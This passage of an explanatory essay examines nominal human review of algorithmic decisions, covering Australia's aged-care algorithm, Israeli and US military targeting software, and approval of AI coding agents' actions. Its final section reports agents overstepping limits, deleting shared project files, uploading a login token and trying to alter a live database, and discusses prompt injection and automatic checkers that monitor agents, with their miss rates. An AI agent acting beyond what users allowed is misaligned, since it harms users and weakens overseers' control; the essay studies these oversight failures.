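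This is a real check, but only of the assessor's answers. A delegate may notice that an assessor has recorded a woman who can't climb stairs as fully mobile, but can't do anything when correct answers lead to an absurd result. The assessor's free-text notes, where unusual circumstances would naturally go, help with writing a support plan but don't affect the funding level. Officials couldn't tell the senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

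The department has a serious argument for the ban. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20 to 25% of packages at the highest level, but in some parts of the country they approved as many as 60%. Differences that large are hard to explain by need alone. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also varied widely with similar defendants, and most of them did worse than their algorithm.

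The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned ministers in April 2026 that the tool doesn't properly capture frailty, the leading predictor of hospitalization and death in older people, or properly screen for elder abuse. If the society is right, applying the formula consistently repeats the same mistake about frail people across the country. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among several features of the program that too often speed up older people's decline.

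Nobody has established how often the algorithm is wrong, and the figures on reviews give only a rough idea. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, Pugh gives a total of 212,549 assessments since the launch and says that only 0.5% of people had asked for a review. Liao reports 989 requests, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had closed 606 of them:

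| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept the decision | 92 |
| Department changed or set aside the decision | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Other or not stated | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all closed requests, and in 59% of those where it clearly either kept or changed the decision. At the earlier hearing, it had reported changing 24 of 181. Some of the changes may have corrected an assessor's answers while the formula worked as designed. As with the insurers' appeals, we can't learn much from either percentage about the people who didn't make a request.

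### Attempts to bring the override back

The department first responded by making it easier to change the answers. Assessors may now reopen and amend a completed assessment, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called a workaround. Delegates can send an assessment back if they find errors. These changes help when someone has ticked the wrong box, but they also tempt an assessor who believes a woman needs level 6 to look for answers that will produce it. Unlike an override, an altered answer leaves no record of the disagreement, and it corrupts the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

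In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston that would let assessors overrule the home care algorithm. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had put the bill's cost at $6 billion to $11 billion. He promised a narrower arrangement that would let delegates pass difficult cases to the head of the department, and he expected it to help only a "small number of people".

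On October 26 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the recommendations that followed Robodebt, including the one on review, explanations and published rules. The investigation did not cover whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent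 review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, correctly adds that an override wouldn't repair the scoring. An override can still help, though. Hotline workers in Allegheny County sent underrated calls for investigation while their software was still faulty.

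The Australian assessors were still using their judgment when the government took the override away, so their judgment had not lapsed before review was abolished. Pugh told senators that the assessors complained most often about losing the ability to change the outcome, more than about the outcomes themselves. Healthed reports that Australia's disability insurance scheme is now moving toward similar tools, which would generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs.

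## Officers approving military targets in Gaza and Iran

Unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, who have to accept the algorithm's result, an officer who approves targets for air strikes can refuse any of them. Both the Israeli and the American military say that people make these decisions. A wrong approval can kill a family or a classroom of children, but it is hard to find out whether officers review targets more carefully than clerks review benefit claims. Armies don't publish how long officers spend on each target or how often they reject one, and the people with the best reason to appeal have often been killed.

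### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously about their work in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), the Guardian's article, reported that Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets.

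The officers said the review shrank within weeks. Before the war, the army had reserved this kind of strike for senior militants and assessed each of them thoroughly, a contrast Fortune (2024) also drew. When it extended the strikes to junior members, there were far too many names to assess this way. At first, officers used Lavender as an aid and checked its results. About two weeks into the war, Abraham reports, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and concluded that the software had marked 90% of them correctly. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. They no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone.

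One officer quoted by Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The armed groups had no female fighters, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

Reviewing all 37,000 names at that pace would take about 206 hours. The table compares this with two slower reviews, and with the time a hypothetical team of 20 officers would need working ten hours a day each.

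| Time per name | Total hours | Days for 20 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 2,467 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 93 |

The team finished in a day by spending twenty seconds on each decision about whether to kill somebody. At thirty minutes each, which is still not long for such a decision, the work would have taken three months.

Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the known error rate was about 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, the software had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But if the staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, for example, chance alone would allow for about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on the full list. If the army later required less evidence before the software marked someone, the list would have grown and its error rate would probably have risen, so the result of the early sample would no longer have applied.

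Checking a target's sex could catch few of these errors. Officers told Abraham that the software sometimes marked militants' relatives, or people who shared a militant's name, and many of them would have been men. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would catch 370 errors and miss 3,330. The 3,700 figure isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because we don't know how many of these people the army bombed, and the figure leaves out bystanders.

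The army's hand-checked sample was a sound way to measure the software's reliability. Most of the organizations in the earlier cases never did anything like it, or did it only after a scandal. But the army apparently took the result as a reason to drop the checks that could have caught the remaining errors. One explanation, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, is that a full check would have changed at most about one decision in ten. But the mistakes harmed other people, and a 10% error rate is five times that of the careless Office A in the imaginary example.

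Officers were also supposed to judge how many civilians a strike might kill and whether the target justified those deaths. McKernan and Davies reported claims that officials had permitted large numbers of civilian deaths, particularly in the early weeks and months of the war. Abraham's sources said the army decided in advance that up to 15 or 20 civilians could be killed for each junior militant. An officer given such a limit only has to check that the expected deaths fall within it, and no longer has to weigh them against the value of the target.

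### The army's denial, and what six witnesses can establish

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a written response to the Guardian. It said it doesn't use artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, and that commanders must assess the expected harm to civilians for each target separately, not by category.

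The Conversation compared the denial with earlier statements by Israeli officials. In 2021, one of them described using machine learning to sift data and produce targets in a previous conflict with Hamas. A pseudonymous book published the same year described a vision of AI-powered warfare, and its author later turned out to be the head of an important Israeli intelligence unit. These statements make it harder to believe that the army had no such software, but they do not show how carefully officers checked the results.

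On that question, the denial and the testimony contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF cites its directives while the officers described what they did in practice. An army can require independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it, just as Cigna had a rule that required a doctor's evaluation. If the database really isn't a list of people to attack, only an officer's examination turns a name into a target, so the quality of that examination matters even more.

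Six witnesses can establish that some officers worked this way. They had first-hand knowledge, and people seldom invent admissions that could get them into serious trouble. But they may have had reason to exaggerate the software's role, since it is easier to blame a machine than oneself. Readers can't tell how senior they were or whether they served together. To learn what share of strikes followed a 20-second review, or how many weeks the practice lasted, an investigator would need time logs like those of the Utah courts, because no number of interviews could establish either.

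*NAZA*, an Israeli-made film from September 2026, draws on conversations with 24 more military and intelligence insiders, also anonymous, though some of the original six may be among them. The army rejects their testimonies too, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). Twenty-four people are harder to dismiss as a disgruntled few than six, but the evidence is still testimony, and the army has released no records that would settle the matter.

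Legal scholars and commentators have taken up the testimony. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violated international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If he is right, the signature was useful even when the review behind it was worthless, because each strike came with a name, a reason and an officer's approval. The testimony supports his account of how the system worked, but it is weaker evidence that anyone designed it for that purpose.

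By the officers' account, the army told them they could stop checking but kept the approval step. This resembles Cigna's arrangement more than the usual idea of automation bias, in which reviewers slowly come to trust a system and grow careless on their own.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It can list and rank possible targets, and suggest which unit should strike and with what weapon. After a strike, it can use damage reports to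 produce a new list within minutes. Officers used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was one part of Maven during the campaign, and Defense One (2026) cautioned against thinking of it as a separate system that ran operations. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. That distinction hardly matters if officers accept nearly all of these points as targets instead of examining each one first.

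The software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Baptist News Global reports that the military struck almost 900 targets in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. Over the first 38 days it struck more than 13,000 by the White House's count, about 340 a day.

These figures measure the pace of the whole campaign, not the time spent reviewing each target. Many people work at once, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war, so a reviewer could have spent hours on a target even if the military hit the next one seconds later. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about two 12-hour shifts for each of 21 people. A military that employs thousands of people to build target lists could manage that. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove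 that review was nominal, whereas the 1.2 seconds spent per claim at Cigna nearly did.

It does mean that somebody had to assign enough reviewers, and Maven is attractive partly because it needs fewer people. Baptist News Global reports that a crew of 20 using Maven matched the work of about 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of the 2,000 weren't there to catch mistakes, but some probably caught them while doing other work. Someone plotting a location by hand, for example, might have noticed a playground.

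Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Klare quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, as saying that the tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the British institute Chatham House, worried that approval could become a formality. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, warned against relying too heavily on machine outputs.

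### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran. A U.N. fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, reports at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead go as high as 180.

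The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. In 2026, American military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

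The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and a government auditor pointed out long-standing defects in 2020. Staff looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its database entry.

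Other safeguards could still have worked. Intelligence officers are expected to verify old target data with newer images or data from another agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. But the images used for Minab were seven years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles, and the site had an old label as a naval target.

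*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a final human review of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, reviewers can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who sees only an old image of a military compound has little reason to ask. There is also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone used it for the Minab strike.

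The reviewers may also have been overloaded. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Nobody has established whether the school was one of them.

### The specialists who weren't there

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a further safeguard, a program to reduce civilian deaths that called for mapping where civilians were and analyzing the risks before an attack. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked at a new center for civilian protection, was one of the program's senior advisers. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed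 over the following year.

The cuts removed about 90% of the civilian-protection staff and reduced CENTCOM's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten people 50 hours each, but one person more than 12 weeks of full-time work. The team might never have planned to look at every target, but one person could hardly have looked at many.

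Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Specialists might also have missed the school, but their job was to ask about civilians, and a search of public sources would have helped, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The cuts removed human judgment but left the approval step in place. A commander still had to authorize every strike in 2026, as in 2024, so the requirement alone gave no sign that less checking was being done before each authorization.

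### Human error or too much trust in Maven

Early reports mostly cleared the software. On March 11, according to Klare, the New York Times quoted officials who considered new technology an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than an analyst and might have found the school online. Other commentators, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also blamed a deeply flawed process for selecting targets rather than whether that process included AI.

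In September 2026 Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes it. By this account, Maven took in the site with its outdated military label and recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to compile a target list from hours to minutes. Bloomberg didn't report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

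The two accounts are largely compatible. People let the database go out of date, Maven passed on the error, and the officers who should have caught it accepted the recommendation. Albergotti reasonably argues that AI could have found the school, but Maven evidently either did not search for it or did not report finding it. A system that can catch such errors protects against them only if someone has set it up to do so, and an officer who knows how much data the system takes in may assume that someone has.

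The evidence now public doesn't show whether Maven made the mistake more likely. People had reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, so the same strike could have happened with paper lists. But a recommendation that arrives on the first day of a war, ranked and matched with a weapon, may look more recent than the data behind it. Someone compiling a list by hand for several hours would also have had more opportunity to question a seven-year-old image.

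The sources also have interests. Officials who blame a database protect an expensive program that the Pentagon wants to expand, while officials who blame overreliance on software may be protecting colleagues. Both groups spoke anonymously and drew on an investigation that outsiders can't read.

Whether this was automation bias depends on what evidence the officers had. Anyone with a web browser could have found the school, but perhaps nothing on the approving officers' screens showed it. If so, more vigilance would have helped little unless they also checked other sources. Like the Michigan staff with their averaged wages, they would have been checking a recommendation against a record that contained the same mistake.

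Maven's published accuracy figures are of little help here because they measure how well it recognizes objects in images. Air Force Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center gives nearly the same figures for recognizing a tank. Maven could have recognized every tank in Iran and still recommended the school, because the mistake was in a database entry about what the building was used for.

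### An unpublished review and a revised Maven

The Pentagon has been slow to say what happened. Members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent (2026) said that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April 2026 and that CENTCOM then held on to it. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". AP (2026) found that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. By then, Cooper had gone no further than testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

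In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). The questions matter because the 2019 analyst had found the error, which is the hardest part of a reviewer's job, but had no channel for getting it corrected. In October Representative Jason Crow asked when the findings would be made public. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on November 3. The findings were still unpublished on October 23.

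The software changed sooner. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reported that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military also gives its analysts more public information about civilian activity, and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official database, so a person has to fix any wrong entry.

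These changes address the fault that led to the strike and may well prevent another like it. But once Maven flags doubtful targets, officers may take the absence of a flag to mean that a target is sound. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated entries and the software flags 18 of them. Officers will review those 18 carefully, but the other two will look the same as the 980 sound targets. Whether officers catch them will depend on how carefully they review targets without a flag. The military could measure this with a planted-error test, but it has not announced one.

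### Maven's early years in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. It found no evidence for a claim advocates of military AI often make, that the technology protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's computer vision arrived at an air base in Somalia in December 2017. The figures below compare the two years on either side of that date, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from the two rows above them.

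| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to more strikes and 19 to a higher death toll per strike. The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster.

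But two other changes at about the same time could each have raised the number of deaths without any software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the requirement that the military be nearly certain the target was present and no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

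Another article in Lawfare describes how the special operations troops who first received Maven in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it rather than go on approving its output. If it stayed disconnected for long, much of the "after" period had little to do with AI, which is an even more basic problem with the comparison. The early models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, though nobody has said this figure applies to Somalia.

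The Somalia figures reflect the combined effect of several decisions, two of which directly weakened human review. The military lowered both the certainty required for a strike and the rank required to approve one. Officers could have followed the new rules conscientiously and still approved strikes that the old rules would have stopped.

Maven's influence is clearer in a 2019 strike in Syria, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm.

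Maven may have detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, during a raid and probably within minutes. The detection wasn't enough to settle that. A correct output can therefore contribute to a wrong strike without appearing as an error in any measure of the software's accuracy.

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars reports that a CENTCOM official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. *‘We want to use it for everything’* (The Independent, 2026) describes an investigation that identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged had used AI. Outsiders can seldom connect a particular death to the software even this closely. The military volunteered that it had used Maven, but it has not published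 how many of the suggested targets its officers rejected.

### Human judgment as a formal requirement

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. It also mainly covers weapons, and Maven is planning software. A missile that flies to a target an officer approved therefore raises few questions under the directive, even if the target came from Maven and the officer reviewed it for 20 seconds.

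An international treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same gap. In November 2026 countries met under a U.N. convention on conventional weapons to decide whether to begin negotiating one. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept, such a treaty would not cover Maven, because the U.N. definition requires a single system that both selects a target and strikes it. A system falls outside that definition if a person presses a button between the two steps.

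David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike. He is probably right. If so, we know whom to blame, but we still don't know whether that person had a realistic chance of learning that the target was a school.

The United States and China have also endorsed human control, in even more general terms. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China called in its account of the talks for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, said the two countries had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed. The officer who checked only that his targets were male would have met even a written version of this requirement, because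 he took part in every decision.

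## Programmers approving the actions of AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents may approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a working day. Each approval usually matters far less than an officer's decision about a target, but we know much more about how well programmers review. The maker of one agent paid for a test that planted errors for more than a thousand people to catch, and published how many dangerous actions they stopped. None of the insurers, courts or armies in the earlier cases has published such a figure.

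A *coding agent* is an AI system that can operate a computer as well as write text. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it may search the project's files, edit some of them, install other software and run tests, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It does much of this by running commands, which are lines of text that tell the computer to do something. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code. A programmer who checks only the code will miss this kind of harm.

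Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log. Its agent, Claude Code, deleted parts of a shared project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each time, according to Anthropic, the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user intended. An agent can also misjudge how many people a change will affect, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file (*prompt injection*). When the agent asks permission first, the user has a chance to stop the action.

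### From permission prompts to an automatic checker

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Like any override rate, these figures can't show how carefully people reviewed the commands, because most of the commands were probably safe. The fall is also hard to interpret because the agent may have improved, and because some users changed their settings between March and August, which slightly changed the group who still saw prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

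Many users had also stopped most of the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A few of these users allowed every command. Far more allowed any command that runs a program in Python or a similar language, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a program that does almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

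*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. People who approve a whole class of commands in advance no longer review any of them.

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, began in March as a trial for teams. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on most plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On October 22 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending the change beyond programming.

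Auto mode sorts actions in three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. A separate AI model, the checker, decides on the rest. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
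3. If the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

On August 14, Anthropic formally removed human review of individual actions for users who keep the default settings, except when the checker gets stuck. Users can still switch back to prompts, and Anthropic recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

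Other companies have done much the same. OpenAI released an automatic reviewer for its agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer makes sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where they needed no approval, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Only three ended with a question to the user. Automatic review is also the default for new users of the coding tool Cursor, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

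OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99% of the actions that reach it, more than the 97% that Claude Code's human users approve. Yet it stopped 90% of the dangerous actions in one of OpenAI's tests, which used invented cases of an agent going too far. The users' high approval rate therefore doesn't prove on its own that they had stopped reading what they approved.

### A planted-error test on 1,053 people

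Anthropic had a research vendor test this directly. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the results with its checker's decisions on the same commands.

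The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the checker stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that the checker had let through. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
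| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If users had also reviewed every command at a prompt, they and the checker together would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Users caught only 5.2% of the commands the checker missed, where their help would have been most valuable, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's catch rate stayed flat. Habit or fatigue is the most likely explanation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading may have reached the 50th sooner, which could explain part of the drop.

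In ordinary work, where nearly all prompts are presumably for harmless actions, Claude Code's users reject 3% of them. Early in a session, the testers were five or six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as these users are to reject an ordinary one. After 50 prompts, the testers rejected 5% of dangerous commands, barely more than the users' 3%, so their answers hardly depended on what the command would do. The comparison is rough because the testers and the users are different people, but a review that stops only 5% of dangerous commands is nominal.

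The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, since the project wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. They might have stopped more commands on their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and every one of them met a dangerous command, which probably happens much less often in real sessions. Airport screeners are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and programmers may be too. We therefore can't tell whether 13.6% is too low or too high for real work. One command each is far too few to judge any individual, but with 1,053 testers the group's average is accurate to within about two percentage points.

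Anthropic also paid for the study and wanted to make the change the result supported. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so the company had more than safety to gain. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the kinds of action the checker was built to block.

The checker did somewhat worse on real cases. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions where its agent had gone too far, the checker missed about nine (17%). It usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automatic checkers missed some overreach when the instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably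 a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The planted-error test suggests that few people still review that way after 50 prompts.

There is also some evidence from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings, those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

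The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that the checker still missed 11% of the commands. He was more worried about prompt injection. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from another company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would leave the checker and the user with less to catch.

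### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single actions, so they don't automatically approve whatever the agent proposes.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do. The programmer usually has an opinion about that already, because it is her project. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is informed before she starts and can judge the plan with little effort. A permission prompt may show a single line whose effect depends on files she hasn't seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script, which could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that people get the most information from plans and previews of file changes.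 They get the least from single-line raw commands, which are the most common kind of prompt.

The programmer also has more to gain from stopping a bad plan than from rejecting a command. A bad plan may waste an hour and produce something she didn't want, whereas most commands are harmless and rejecting one only delays her work. She has to judge a plan only once per task, while commands need her approval every few minutes.

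The 39% does not measure how often review catches dangerous actions, however. A programmer may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design, and a plan she approves can still lead to a dangerous command that it didn't mention. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to supervise agents mainly to get the result they want, and a plan helps them do that far more than a permission prompt does.

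A more informative prompt can improve people's decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved recipient, but had built the file from data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

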